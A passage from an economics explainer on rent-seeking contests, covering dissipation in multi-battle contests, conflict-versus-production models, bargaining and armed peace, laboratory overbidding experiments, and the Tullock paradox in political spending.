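| First | 65.6 | 65.6 | 32.8 | Always |
| Second, with A ahead | 75 | 25 | 18.8 | Always |
| Third, at 1–1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25% |

Total spending averages 32.8 + 18.8 + 0.25 × 50 = 64.1, or exactly 41/64 of the prize, compared with 50 for a single battle. Spending drops in the second battle because B has little to hope for and A no longer needs to try so hard. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it keeps the total well below the full prize of 100.

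Discouragement does not always reduce total spending. If the highest spender wins each battle, a rival who loses the first one gives up, because winning the second would only lead to a third battle with an expected gain of zero. The first battle is therefore worth the full 100 to both players, and between them they spend all of it there.

Deng and colleagues ask how much rivals can lose in such contests if the battles go on for a long time. They assume battles in which luck plays a substantial part, including Tullock contests with r no higher than 1, and two players. Their first theorem is an upper bound:

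dissipation rate < 1 − k^L

k is the share of the prize that each of two equal rivals keeps in a single battle, and L is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest. For a plain lottery, k is 1/4. A best-of-three contest can end after two battles, so L is 2 and the dissipation rate must be below 1 − (1/4)², or about 94%.

In a best-of-three contest, for example, the player who is ahead or level has at least as much to gain from the next battle as the other, so its expected payoff is at least a quarter of what it would be after winning that battle. Two wins in a row bring the whole prize, so at the start each player expects at least 1/4 × 1/4 of it. This bound is loose, since the actual dissipation rate is 64%, but the same reasoning shows that no contest that can end after a finite number of battles dissipates the entire prize.

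The bound rises towards 100% as the minimum length grows, so it leaves open whether very long contests use up nearly everything. A tug-of-war, which goes to the first player to get a set number of wins ahead, does not. With plain-lottery battles, the equations of Deng and colleagues give these rates:

| Wins needed | Tug-of-war (wins ahead) | Wins in a row | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
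| 2 | 62.8% | 68.4% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 78.2% | 98.4% |

Requiring a still larger lead in the tug-of-war hardly changes the rate. When the required lead is three, a player who is one ahead wins the next battle 81% of the time, and a player who is two ahead wins it 98% of the time because the other has practically given up. Requiring a larger lead therefore adds battles at the end that neither player fights seriously.

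Deng and colleagues trace this to a property they call exchangeability, which means that the number of wins matters but their order does not. An early win therefore keeps its full value however many battles follow. They prove that in contests with this property, including a best-of-101 and a tug-of-war, dissipation stays below a fixed ceiling of less than 100%, no matter how long the contest becomes.

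If a player needs several wins in a row, a single loss wipes out the whole lead, so the player behind always has a reason to compete. The dissipation rate rises toward 100% as the number of wins required increases.

Deng and colleagues turn this into a general condition, which they call transient dominance. Rivals spend nearly the whole value of the prize if each is almost certain to be close to defeat at some point before the contest ends. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and A and B each have a 99% chance of reaching a position from which they expect to gain at most 1. A's expected gain at the start can't exceed what it expects to have later, which is at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2. The same is true of B, so together they expect to keep at most 4 and must spend at least 96 on average.

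The theorem is useful for predicting heavy spending from frequent reversals. The converse also holds but is less informative than it seems. If total spending is above 99, both players expect to gain less than 1 from the start, so they already count as close to defeat before the first battle.

One way to produce reversals is to add random resets to a tug-of-war. If the score has any fixed chance of returning to zero after each battle, the rate approaches 100% as the required lead grows.

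Another is what Deng and colleagues call an iterated incumbency contest. A coin toss makes one player the incumbent. In each round the environment may change, as when digital cameras replaced film, and the challenger then gets a chance to take over. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round wins the prize. Suppose a challenge comes in every round, each battle is a plain lottery, and the incumbent needs one win to stay in place while the challenger needs two in a row. The challenger succeeds in one round out of eight. With one round, the players together spend 31% of the prize, because the challenger hardly tries. They spend 80% with five rounds and 90% with ten, and the total approaches 91% as more rounds are added.

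A stronger incumbent raises the limit, but the contest approaches it more slowly. If the challenger needs three wins in a row, the limit is 99.8%, but the players spend only 45% of the prize over twenty rounds and 95% over a hundred. Deng and colleagues suggest this pattern describes firms such as Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, whose lead lasted only until the technology changed, and species that have to keep adapting to hold their place. In both cases the loss depends on how often the environment changes before somebody wins for good.

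## 1988 to 2007: From a share of the prize to a share of an agent's resources

Two AI agents with 1,000 each are competing for a block of computing time worth 100 to either of them. In a plain lottery they spend 25 each. Their dissipation rate is 50%, but each has used only 2.5% of its funds. For a prize that comes from outside, like this one, the conversion is

average budget share = dissipation rate × value of the prize / rivals' combined resources

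or 50% × 100 / 2,000 = 2.5%. The average can hide large differences. If one agent has 100 and the other 1,900, both still spend 25, which is a quarter of the poorer agent's funds and 1.3% of the richer one's.

When agents compete in many contests over a year, the share of their resources they spend depends on whether those resources include their winnings. Suppose two agents have no income except prizes and compete for forty prizes worth 100 each. Together they take in 4,000 and spend 2,000 on the contests, so the share of their budget they spend equals the dissipation rate, one half.

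Often, though, rivals want something that one of them has made or already holds, and their spending on the fight also shrinks the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, complained that papers on rent seeking generally left out the other uses of the rivals' resources. In a model that included them, the value of the prize would typically depend on what the rivals chose to do.

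### Production and fighting

Hirshleifer (1988) had built such a model a year earlier in *The analytics of continuing conflict*. In it, people, groups and nations weigh producing and trading against seizing or defending resources as ways of getting an income, and do each to the extent that it is profitable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the idea back to a 1954 model by Trygve Haavelmo, which other economists almost entirely ignored.

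In the simplest version, each of n agents has resources R, spends x of them on fighting and turns the rest into output one for one. "Fighting" means any spending that only strengthens an agent's claim, so it includes guards and lawyers as well as weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas put all output into a common pool, which the agents compete to win in a contest under Tullock's rule.

Few agents stand to lose everything, so suppose instead that rivals can capture only a fraction s of all output, and each agent keeps the other 1 − s of its own. The formulas below for s under 100% extend Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model and do not come from their chapter. Agent i ends up with

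U(i) = (1 − s) × [R − x(i)] + p(i) × s × (total output of all agents)

Take a plain lottery in which all the agents behave alike. An agent that moves one more unit into fighting gives up one unit of output. It would have kept 1 − s of that unit for certain and won back an average of s/n from the pool, so

cost of one more unit of fighting = 1 − s + s/n

That unit raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x), and the pool holds s × n × (R − x), so

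gain from one more unit of fighting = s(n − 1)(R − x) / (nx)

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

x/R = s(n − 1)/n

Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that when everything is contested, two agents each spend half their resources on fighting. When the contested share, s, is 20%, two agents each spend 10% of their resources and ten agents each spend 18%.

An example with two agents confirms the 10%. Each has 1,000 and spends 100 on fighting. Each then produces 900 and keeps 720, and the other 180 goes into the pool, which holds 360. If an agent spends one more unit on fighting, it loses 0.9 through lower production, but its chance of winning the pool rises by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25% × 360 = 0.9. Neither agent therefore gains by changing its budget, and each ends up with 720 + 180 = 900 on average. If neither had fought, each would have had 1,000.

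The factor (n − 1)/n is the dissipation rate of a plain lottery over a fixed prize, so the budget share here is that rate times s. This is partly a coincidence, because two effects of fighting cancel in a plain lottery. Fighting shrinks the pool, which makes winning worth less, but an agent who spends a unit on fighting gives up less than a full unit, because rivals might have captured some of the lost output anyway.

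They cancel only if one compares the spending with the pool as it would have been without fighting, which is 400 in the example. The agents spend 200 between them, which is 50% of that pool but 56% of the 360 left to win. If everything were contested, they would spend 1,000 to fight over the remaining 1,000. Consistent with this, *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) finds that, where one can compare the two kinds of model, agents tend to spend relatively more on redistribution when they fight over wealth in a conflict model than when they seek a rent.

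A new rival also has different effects in the two models. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, points out that a newcomer to a contest over a fixed prize only divides it further, while a newcomer who also produces adds to the pool. In a lottery for a fixed prize of 100, increasing the number of rivals from two to ten cuts each rival's spending from 25 to 9 and its net gain from 25 to 1. When agents with resources of 1,000 each fight over everything they produce, the same increase raises each agent's spending on fighting from 500 to 900 and cuts its income from 500 to 100. Income falls proportionally less in the second model, but each agent spends a larger share of its resources on fighting.

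A more decisive contest raises the share too. Under Tullock's general rule, the gain from one more unit of fighting is r times as large. Writing k for s(n − 1)/n, the condition becomes r × k × (R − x)/x = 1 − k, so

x/R = rk / (1 − k + rk)

When everything is contested (s = 1), this formula reduces to Hausken's, r(n − 1)/[1 + r(n − 1)]. For two agents and r = 2, the general formula gives 2s/(2 + s). Garfinkel and Skaperdas keep r at or below 1, which guarantees that a solution of this kind is an equilibrium. At r = 2, one has to compare the solution with other budgets, including zero. For two agents, no other budget does better, so the solution is an equilibrium.

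| Contested share (s) | 2 agents, r = 1 | 10 agents, r = 1 | 2 agents, r = 2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 66.7% | 100% |

When s is small, multiplying the dissipation rate by s is still a good approximation if r is not 1. Two rivals with r = 2 together spend as much as a fixed prize is worth, so for s = 20% the approximation gives 20% instead of the correct 18.2%. It is much less accurate when nearly everything is contested, giving 100% instead of 67%.

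### A ceiling on the average share

The last column of the table does not depend on the contest rule, because an agent can always stop fighting. At worst, it loses the whole contested part of its output and keeps (1 − s)R. No agent can expect less than this in equilibrium, since otherwise it would disarm. The n agents together therefore expect at least n(1 − s)R.

What they end up with altogether is whatever they did not spend on fighting, because the contest only moves the pool from one agent to another:

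nR − total fighting ≥ n(1 − s)R

total fighting / nR ≤ s

So on average agents cannot spend more than the contested share of their resources on fighting. The proof uses the identity that links dissipation to the rivals' gains and, like that identity, holds for random budgets and any number of rivals. If fighting also destroys output, the limit applies to the sum of spending and destruction, where s is the share that an unarmed agent would lose.

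Two agents are enough to reach the ceiling if the one that spends more on fighting always takes the pool. When each has 1,000 and s is 20%, they choose their fighting budgets at random between 0 and 360. The average budget is exactly 200, and each agent expects to end up with 800, the same as if it had spent nothing on fighting.

The ceiling limits the average, and a poor agent can exceed it. In a plain lottery between two agents with different resources, both spend the same amount on fighting, s/2 times their average resources. If s is 20% and the agents have 400 and 1,600, each spends 100, which is 25% of the poorer agent's resources and about 6% of the richer one's. On average, the poorer agent ends up with 420, more than it started with, and the richer one with 1,380.

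Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It is stronger when everything is contested. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two equally productive agents then end up with equal incomes even if they began with unequal resources, as long as the poorer one had more than a third of what the richer one had, which is the threshold for a plain lottery. The poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production and more to win from the other's output.

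Productivity works in the same direction. Suppose two agents have 1,000 each and everything is contested, but A gets four units of output from each unit of resources and B gets one. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations, A spends 417 on fighting and B spends 833. A spends less because each unit it puts into fighting would have produced four times as much output as a unit of B's. B wins two thirds of the time, although A makes nearly all of the 2,500 that they fight over. A very productive agent may spend a smaller share of its resources on fighting than the formulas for equal agents suggest, and still lose more.

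The formulas with r rest on Tullock's rule, so they never give a share of zero when anything is contested. Under the difference rule, sometimes no agent fights, or only one does. In an example of Hirshleifer's, a fixed prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first spends 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the second does better to spend nothing and accept its 7% chance of winning.

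Fighting can leave agents with too little to live on. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that a situation where everyone fights for their own share can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Ten agents who contest everything in a plain lottery each keep a tenth of their resources, which may well be below that minimum.

### Why rivals might settle

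All this assumes that the agents fight over the pool. The obvious objection is that sensible rivals would not. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the final outcome, both would have done better to agree on it in advance.

Suppose the two agents with 1,000 each have both spent 100 on arms, the pool holds 360, and an open fight would destroy a quarter of it. Each then expects 50% × 270 = 135 from fighting, so both are better off with any division that gives each more than 135, such as 180 each. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add two reasons to settle even when fighting destroys nothing. Risk-averse rivals prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble, and a winner who takes everything may not be able to use it well. For example, a country may conquer more land than it has people to farm.

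Fearon asks what could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal, and he accepts three answers. The first is that one side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose B knows it would win 70% of the time. It then expects 189 from fighting and will refuse an even split of 180. A could offer more, but a weak B would also claim to be strong to get the better offer. If A thinks B is probably bluffing, A may do best to hold out and accept some risk of a fight.

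The second is that a rival may be unable to make a promise it would later want to keep. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through a case with two periods in which the loser of a war disappears. Suppose the rivals contest 100 in each period, under a rule like the plain lottery, and a war now would destroy 10% of both prizes. The winner would get 90 twice, so fighting is worth an average of 90 to each side. If they settle, each gets 50 now and 50 in the next period, but has to spend 22.5 on arms to keep the second 50, which leaves 77.5. Both sides therefore prefer war, though each would rather have a peace without arms. They would settle if a war destroyed more than 20%. At 30%, for example, fighting would be worth 70 and settling 82.5, because each side would spend only 17.5 on arms.

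The rivals in this example fight because they care about the future, although economists often expect patient rivals to cooperate. If these rivals cared only about the present, they would always settle. The lecture outline *The Causes of War* lists the costs of peace as a cause of war separate from Fearon's three.

A division can also fail because the balance of strength changes after the rivals agree on it. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of the country's resources. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and either side may reject the deal and fight. Both sides see the shock, so neither has private information.

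Suppose again that war destroys a quarter of the resources. If the rebels' chance of winning could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, each side needs at most 60% × 75% = 45% of the resources to stay peaceful, so an even split always keeps the peace. If the range is 30% to 70%, each side might need 52.5%, and no division can guarantee peace. Taylor finds that a government facing little uncertainty offers the rebels enough to guarantee peace, but one facing a lot of uncertainty offers them less and risks war.

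Fearon's third answer is that the rivals may want something they cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds this less convincing, since they could pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Rivals could in principle draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser would have to give up the prize while it could still fight for it.

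### The cost of an armed peace

Even if these obstacles are rare and rivals nearly always settle, the rivals may still spend a great deal on fighting capacity. In the example with a pool of 360, they had already spent 100 on arms before they bargained. An unarmed agent could not have made a threat and could have expected little from the pool.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that how heavily rivals arm depends on how they divide the pool. If each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a fight, one more unit of arms brings in as much as it would in a war, relative to what the agent gives up for it. The agents therefore arm just as heavily as if they expected to fight. Settling saves whatever a war would have destroyed, but the formulas for the share of its budget each agent spends on arms do not change.

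They arm less if they split the surplus, so that each gets what it would expect from fighting plus half of what they save by not fighting. Arms then affect only the part of the pool that would survive a war, so the more destructive the war would be, the less they arm. If everything is contested in a plain lottery and a war would destroy half the pool, each spends a third of its resources on arms instead of a half. If the same calculation is extended to s = 20%, where only a fifth is contested, splitting the surplus cuts the share from 10% to 5.3%.

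Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a comparison of three bargaining rules in which rivals arm more heavily the more a rule depends on what each could get by fighting, but neither side ends up in a better bargaining position. They conclude that a norm against making threats could leave everyone better off even where nobody enforces it. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, also finds that division rules and bargaining norms have real economic effects.

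The objection that rivals would settle therefore lowers the estimate, but doesn't by itself reduce it to zero, since countries at peace still pay for armies. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) puts world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3% of world output, with national shares ranging from around 1% in Japan to around 7% in Saudi Arabia. Read loosely, the ceiling would imply that rivals could capture or destroy at least 2.3% of world output if nobody defended it, though governments also keep armies for other reasons.

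Rivals can save the cost of arming only if they agree before they arm, on terms that don't depend on arms, or agree to limit the arms themselves. Both kinds of agreement are hard to enforce. Suppose the two agents with 1,000 each and s at 20% promise to spend nothing on fighting. If both keep the promise, each has 1,000 a year. If one secretly spends 1, it takes the whole pool and ends the year with about 1,200, leaving the other with 800. If they then go back to fighting, each gets 900 a year.

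Cheating thus gains 200 once and loses 100 in every later year. It doesn't pay if each agent values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's. The figure is the same for any s, because a larger contested share raises the gain and the later loss in proportion. It does depend on the number of agents. With ten, a cheat takes everyone's contribution to the pool, gaining 1,800 once and losing 180 a year, so the agreement holds only if each of them values next year's income at 91% of this year's or more. (Garfinkel and Skaperdas also cite models in which rivals who care more about the future arm more heavily, so patience is no guarantee.)

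Inspections make the promise not to arm easier to keep. If each agent can see within a month that another has started to arm, a cheat gains for one month instead of a year. Two agents can then keep the promise if each values next month's income at least two thirds as much as this month's, as all but the most impatient would.

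## 1989 to the present: People in laboratory contests spend more than predicted

Contest theory assumes that rivals spend the amount that maximizes their expected payoff. Since 1989 economists have tested this by having people, mostly students, compete for real money. In plain lotteries, people usually spend far more than the predicted equilibrium amount. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta 2013) collected 39 results from 30 studies of lotteries between equal rivals. The median result was 72% above the prediction, and 28 of the studies found a statistically significant excess.

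The latest pooled analysis, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), uses the same 39 results to examine the causes of overspending, so it gives no new estimate of its size. In their model, each extra rival adds about 21 percentage points to the excess. People who play only once exceed the prediction by 45 points more than people who play many rounds against changing opponents. The single-round figure is shaky because it depends on seven results, all from the United States and five from one study. Chowdhury and Marini also acknowledge that they could not give larger studies more weight because they lacked the sample sizes.

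### A standard experiment

Potters and colleagues ran a typical experiment in Amsterdam in 1996. Twelve or fourteen students sat at computers separated by partitions and played 30 rounds. In each round the computer paired them at random for a plain lottery with a prize of 13 points. Each student could buy up to 15 tokens at one point each and kept any points left over. After each round they saw how many tokens the other student had bought and who had won. Each point was worth 5 Dutch cents, and students went home with about $15.

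In equilibrium, each student buys three tokens. Every student had a table of average earnings for each combination of choices, which showed that buying more than three never earned more than buying three, whatever the other student did. Three was the most common choice, but the average was 5.05, or 68% above the equilibrium. On average, the pairs spent 78% of the prize instead of the predicted 46%, and in 21% of cases they spent more than the prize.

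In other sessions, the student with more tokens won for certain. The average bid was 5.96, against a prediction of 6, and total spending exceeded the prize in 38% of cases, against a prediction of 39%. However, the students did not spread their bids as evenly as the theory predicts.

The amount of overspending has been very different in other experiments. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first one in 1989, in which pairs competed in a lottery for $8. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports that participants spent an average of $2.24 each, only 12% above the equilibrium of $2. Potters and colleagues criticise the design because participants could keep adding to their spending during a set time, whereas in the theory both rivals choose once, at the same time.

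Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, compared lotteries with all-pay auctions. They found larger losses in the auctions, as the theory predicts, but more spending than predicted in both. In the lottery, four rivals competed for a prize of 200 and spent 55 each instead of the predicted 37.5, or 110% of the prize in total. Potters and colleagues object that the participants had limited cash and that an all-pay auction with four bidders has many equilibria. Neither objection explains the excess, because limited cash would normally hold spending down and total spending averages 100% of the prize in all of those equilibria.

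Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky's all-pay auctions, published in 2006, produced much more overspending. Groups of 4, 6, 8 or 12 people bid against the same opponents for ten rounds. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, report that the groups of four bid an average total of 194% of the prize, and that their total exceeded the prize 84% of the time. They suggest that the Amsterdam pairs did much better because a contest between two people is simpler, the students had 30 rounds to learn, and they received a small sum each round instead of a large one at the start.

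### How often the group loses money

When rivals spend 72% more than predicted, whether they lose money as a group depends on how many of them there are. Two rivals, predicted to spend 50% of the prize between them, would spend 86% and keep 14%, while four rivals, predicted to spend 75%, would spend 129% and lose 29%. The table groups Sheremeta's 39 lottery results by the number of rivals, with dissipation rates calculated from his figures for average spending.

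| Rivals | Number of results | Equilibrium rate | Median measured rate | Results above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50% | about 75% | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 67% | 111% | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 75% | 143% | 11 |
| 5, 9 or 10 | 3 | 80–90% | 285% | 3 |

Pairs rarely lose money, and when they do, they lose less than 3% of the prize. Groups of four nearly always lose money, which participants can afford only because the experimenter gives them money at the start.

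These studies differ in many ways besides the number of rivals. Wooyoung Lim, Alexander Matros and Theodore Turocy varied only that number, with a prize of 1,000 and an endowment of 1,200. The equilibrium amount falls from 250 each with two rivals to 188 with four and 99 with nine, but their participants spent 325, 302 and 326. Because spending per person hardly fell, the total grew almost in proportion to the number of rivals, from 65% of the prize with two to 293% with nine.

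Someone who calculated carefully would stay out of such a contest. In the median group of four, any three members together spend about 107 on a prize of 100. The first unit the fourth spends therefore buys less than a 1% chance of winning 100, which is worth less than one unit, and each further unit adds an even smaller chance.

### Mistakes and the size of the endowment

People may overspend because they make mistakes and have more room to err upwards than downwards. Economists model this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better-paying amounts more often but not always. In the extreme case, a person who understands nothing picks any affordable amount with equal probability and so spends half the endowment on average. If the endowment and the prize are both 100, that average is 50, well above the Nash equilibrium for any number of rivals.

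To test whether random choice could explain overspending, Sheremeta changed the most that people could spend. Four rivals competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. When the limit was 60, people spent an average of 29.3, close to the 30 expected if they chose at random. When it was 40, they spent an average of 21.0, close to the 20 expected from random choice. Average spending fell from above the equilibrium to slightly below it, even though the lower limit was still far above the equilibrium.

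A limit of 40 would also restrain someone who wanted to spend 50 for the joy of winning. But that joy would not bring the average below 22.5, so mistakes must explain at least part of the result. Sheremeta cautions that people with the lower limit also had less money, which may have changed how freely they spent.

He uses the same idea to explain the two studies that found no significant overspending. In one, people could spend up to 20 on a prize of 72. They spent 9.4 on average, close to the 10 that random choice would give and well below the equilibrium of 13.5. The explanation fits the other study less well. The limit there was 24 and the equilibrium was 8, so random choice would have given 12, but pairs spent 8.1. They played repeatedly against the same opponent, so some may have been cooperating.

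The contrast between the two contests in Amsterdam also suggests that mistakes contribute to overspending. In the lottery, the equilibrium of 3 is near the bottom of the range from 0 to 15, so random errors raise the average. When the highest spender wins, sensible bids run from 0 to 12 with a predicted average of 6, so errors within that range cancel out. Potters and colleagues found overspending only in the lottery. A wish to win or to beat the other student should have raised spending in both contests.

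Wrong guesses about a rival's spending are a less likely cause of overspending. If A and B compete for a prize of 100, A's best choice is never more than 25, whatever B spends. It is 21.6 if B spends 10, and 20.7 if B spends 50. With four rivals, A might reasonably spend more than the equilibrium amount if it expected the others to spend very little, but the others usually spend too much, and most experiments let people see this. Sheremeta also cites contests in which people moved second, knew exactly what their rival had spent, and still overspent.

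Mistakes can persist because they often cost little. If B spends the equilibrium amount of 25, A loses only 0.5 on average by spending 30 instead of 25. The draw adds either 100 or nothing to A's earnings, so A would need very many rounds to notice the difference.

If this is the problem, people should do better when rivals share the prize in proportion to their spending instead of holding a lottery for it. The equilibrium is the same, but people can judge their choices more easily from their earnings. Subhasish Chowdhury, Roman Sheremeta and Theodore Turocy made this comparison in 2014 and found almost no overspending when people shared the prize. Sharing also removes the chance to be the sole winner, so the result could be due to easier learning, less excitement, or both.

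Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, varied what people learned after each round. When people knew only their own earnings, spending converged to the equilibrium if they shared the prize in proportion to their spending, but usually exceeded the prize in the lottery. Adding information about rivals' choices and earnings lowered spending in the lottery, which suggests that people there had lacked useful feedback. It raised spending when people shared the prize, perhaps because some copied whoever earned most. If A and B share a prize of 100 after spending 30 and 20, A earns 30 and B earns 20. The bigger spender earns more whenever total spending is below the prize, so copying the top earner raises spending and leaves everyone with less.

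A larger endowment gives people more room for mistakes, but in Chowdhury and Marini's model, overspending peaks when the endowment is about 1.4 times the prize and falls beyond that. They suggest that people with plenty of money care less about winning a little extra. Curtis Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less when they had earned their endowment beforehand, and also when they received it in small portions instead of a lump sum.

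### Pleasure in winning and relative standing

People may value winning for its own sake. To measure this, Sheremeta had people play 30 rounds of a four-person lottery for a prize of 120 and then asked how much they would spend on a prize of zero. More than 40% spent something, although they knew they would have to pay and could win nothing. Those who spent more on the prize of zero also tended to have spent more on the real prize (correlation 0.31).

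He acknowledges two weaknesses in the test. People may spend on a prize worth nothing because they think the experimenter expects it, or because they are confused, and confused people would overspend on the real prize too. Pleasure in winning would also have to be large to explain the results. People spent 34.1 on average on the prize of 120, and the equilibrium is that high only if winning is worth an extra 62 to each of them, yet more than half spent nothing when the prize was worth nothing. Pleasure in winning probably explains the behaviour of some people, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole average.

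Others may care about earning more than their rivals. Shakun Mago, Anya Samak and Sheremeta fitted a model with both motives to their participants' choices and estimated that 67% sought a higher relative payoff and 51% got some pleasure from winning. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues first measured people's attitudes through choices about dividing money. Those who were spiteful or disliked inequality then worked harder in contests. This evidence is stronger because the researchers measured these attitudes separately instead of inferring them from the overspending they are supposed to explain.

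If each rival cares only about the gap between its own earnings and the average of the others', total spending in a plain lottery equals the prize, whether there are two rivals or ten. This motive could therefore explain why pairs spend 75% of the prize, but not why groups of four spend 143%, unless people would be willing to lose a dollar to make a rival lose less than a dollar. When the highest spender wins, two people with this motive would together bid 200% of the prize on average, compared with the 92% that the Amsterdam students bid.

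### Misjudged chances and attitudes to risk

Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. This bias could cause overspending in a lottery with many rivals, where each has a small chance of winning. With fifteen rivals, the standard formula for the bias predicts slightly more spending than theory does without it. But with two rivals it predicts only 26% of the prize instead of 50%, and with four only 43% instead of 75%. Most of the overspending in laboratories occurs in groups of these sizes. Sheremeta notes that nobody had tested the explanation directly, but on these figures the bias cannot be the main cause.

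*Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence raises spending when players still expect a low chance of winning, and can then push total spending above the value of the prize. When players think they are very likely to win, more overconfidence lowers spending because they see less need for extra effort. An overconfident player in an even two-player contest already expects to win, so overconfidence does not explain why pairs overspend either.

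In several experiments, people who avoided risk in other choices spent less in contests. People who particularly dislike losses also spend less, though in Xiaojing Kong's experiment even they spent more than the equilibrium amount. Differences in these attitudes help to explain why some people spend much more than others, but they don't explain why average spending is so high, because aversion to risk and losses lowers it.

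### How far experience helps

The Amsterdam students bought an average of 4.5 tokens in the last ten rounds of the lottery, down from 5.05 over all thirty, but still 50% above the equilibrium.

Lugovskyy and colleagues ran much longer all-pay auctions, with 60 rounds, four bidders and a prize of 1,000. Some people faced new opponents every round, and others faced the same ones throughout. In another version, they subtracted 1,000 from every bid, so the lowest possible bid was −1,000 instead of zero. This doesn't change the incentives, but they suspected that people avoid bidding zero because it feels like not taking part. The table shows total spending as a share of the prize, measured from the lowest possible bid.

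| Rounds | New opponents | Same opponents | Same opponents, shifted bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 215% | 177% | 163% |
| 11–20 | 165% | 137% | 140% |
| 21–30 | 161% | 142% | 124% |
| 31–40 | 123% | 125% | 111% |
| 41–50 | 133% | 127% | 121% |
| 51–60 | 125% | 116% | 100% |

Experience removed most of the excess. With new opponents, nearly all of the improvement came in the first forty rounds. Only the shifted version ended at the predicted 100%. People chose the lowest possible bid 44% of the time in that version, compared with 31% in the ordinary auction with the same opponents, so part of the overspending came from how the experimenters presented the choice. Few lobbyists or litigants get forty attempts at the same contest with full results after each one, so the early rounds may be a better guide to their behaviour.

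Some people even bid more than the prize is worth, which guarantees a loss. In Gneezy and Smorodinsky's auctions this happened only in the first five rounds, but Lugovskyy and colleagues found it throughout their sixty rounds. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, a 2025 experiment in which people bid in two stages, a person's total bid exceeded the prize about 10% of the time. These people may have been reluctant to give up in the second stage because they had already spent money in the first.

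Communication can reduce spending more than practice does. When Timothy Cason, Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang let two rivals communicate, the rivals usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people often accepted a coin toss instead of a contest, even when one side was stronger or the result of the toss was not binding.

### Which causes are peculiar to people

Several of these causes depend on human feelings, including pleasure in winning, spite, freer spending of unearned money, and discomfort at bidding zero. A decision-maker without those feelings would have no reason to overspend because of them. Concern for relative standing is a partial exception, because a decision-maker that learns by copying the most successful competitor, or is rewarded for beating others, may spend as though it cared about rank.

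Any decision-maker that sometimes chooses badly, even one without feelings, will tend to overspend when the best amount is small compared with what it can spend. With ten rivals and a prize of 100, the best amount is 9, so an error can lower spending by at most 9 but can raise it by far more. These errors shrink if the decision-maker can calculate the odds or practise with clear feedback. A limit on each bid also helps, and Sheremeta's experiment suggests that it can help even when set well above the equilibrium amount.

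## 1993 to the present: Field measurements and the puzzle of low spending

Participants in laboratory contests usually spend too much on small prizes, but in politics, visible spending on favours is often a tiny fraction of what the favours are worth. Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million. At an ordinary rate of return, that money could have earned donors $250–300 million at most, yet government spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. Economists now call this the Tullock paradox.

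Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder's *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) found that the gap remained three decades later. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised and spent $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. The contributions of individual industries appear just as small compared with what those industries received.

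| Industry | Contributions | What it received | Contributions as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in subsidies (whole energy industry) | 2% |
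| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | over $5 billion in five years | 0.004% |

The last column is not a dissipation rate, because most of the $134 billion paid for weapons and services that cost money to produce. If a tenth of it was profit that rivals could capture, the share is 0.1%. Contributions also leave out lobbying, on which interest groups spent about $3 billion in 1997–98, ten times what their political action committees (PACs) gave. PACs collect donations from a firm's managers or a union's members and pass them to candidates. If the sugar industry lobbied in the same proportion, its share rises from 0.004% to 0.04%. Even with these corrections, most of the figures are far below the 50% of the prize that two equal rivals would together spend in a plain lottery.

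### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In a more recent case, economists can estimate the value of the prize. From 2018 the United States put tariffs on most Chinese goods, and firms could ask the government's trade office to exempt particular products. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied about 7,000 requests from listed companies, of which the office approved 14.6%. A firm's share price rose by about 0.55% in the five days around an approval, a gain of $51 million for the median firm. Investors had presumably already expected some chance of approval. If they put that chance at 14.6%, the full value of an exemption was about $60 million.

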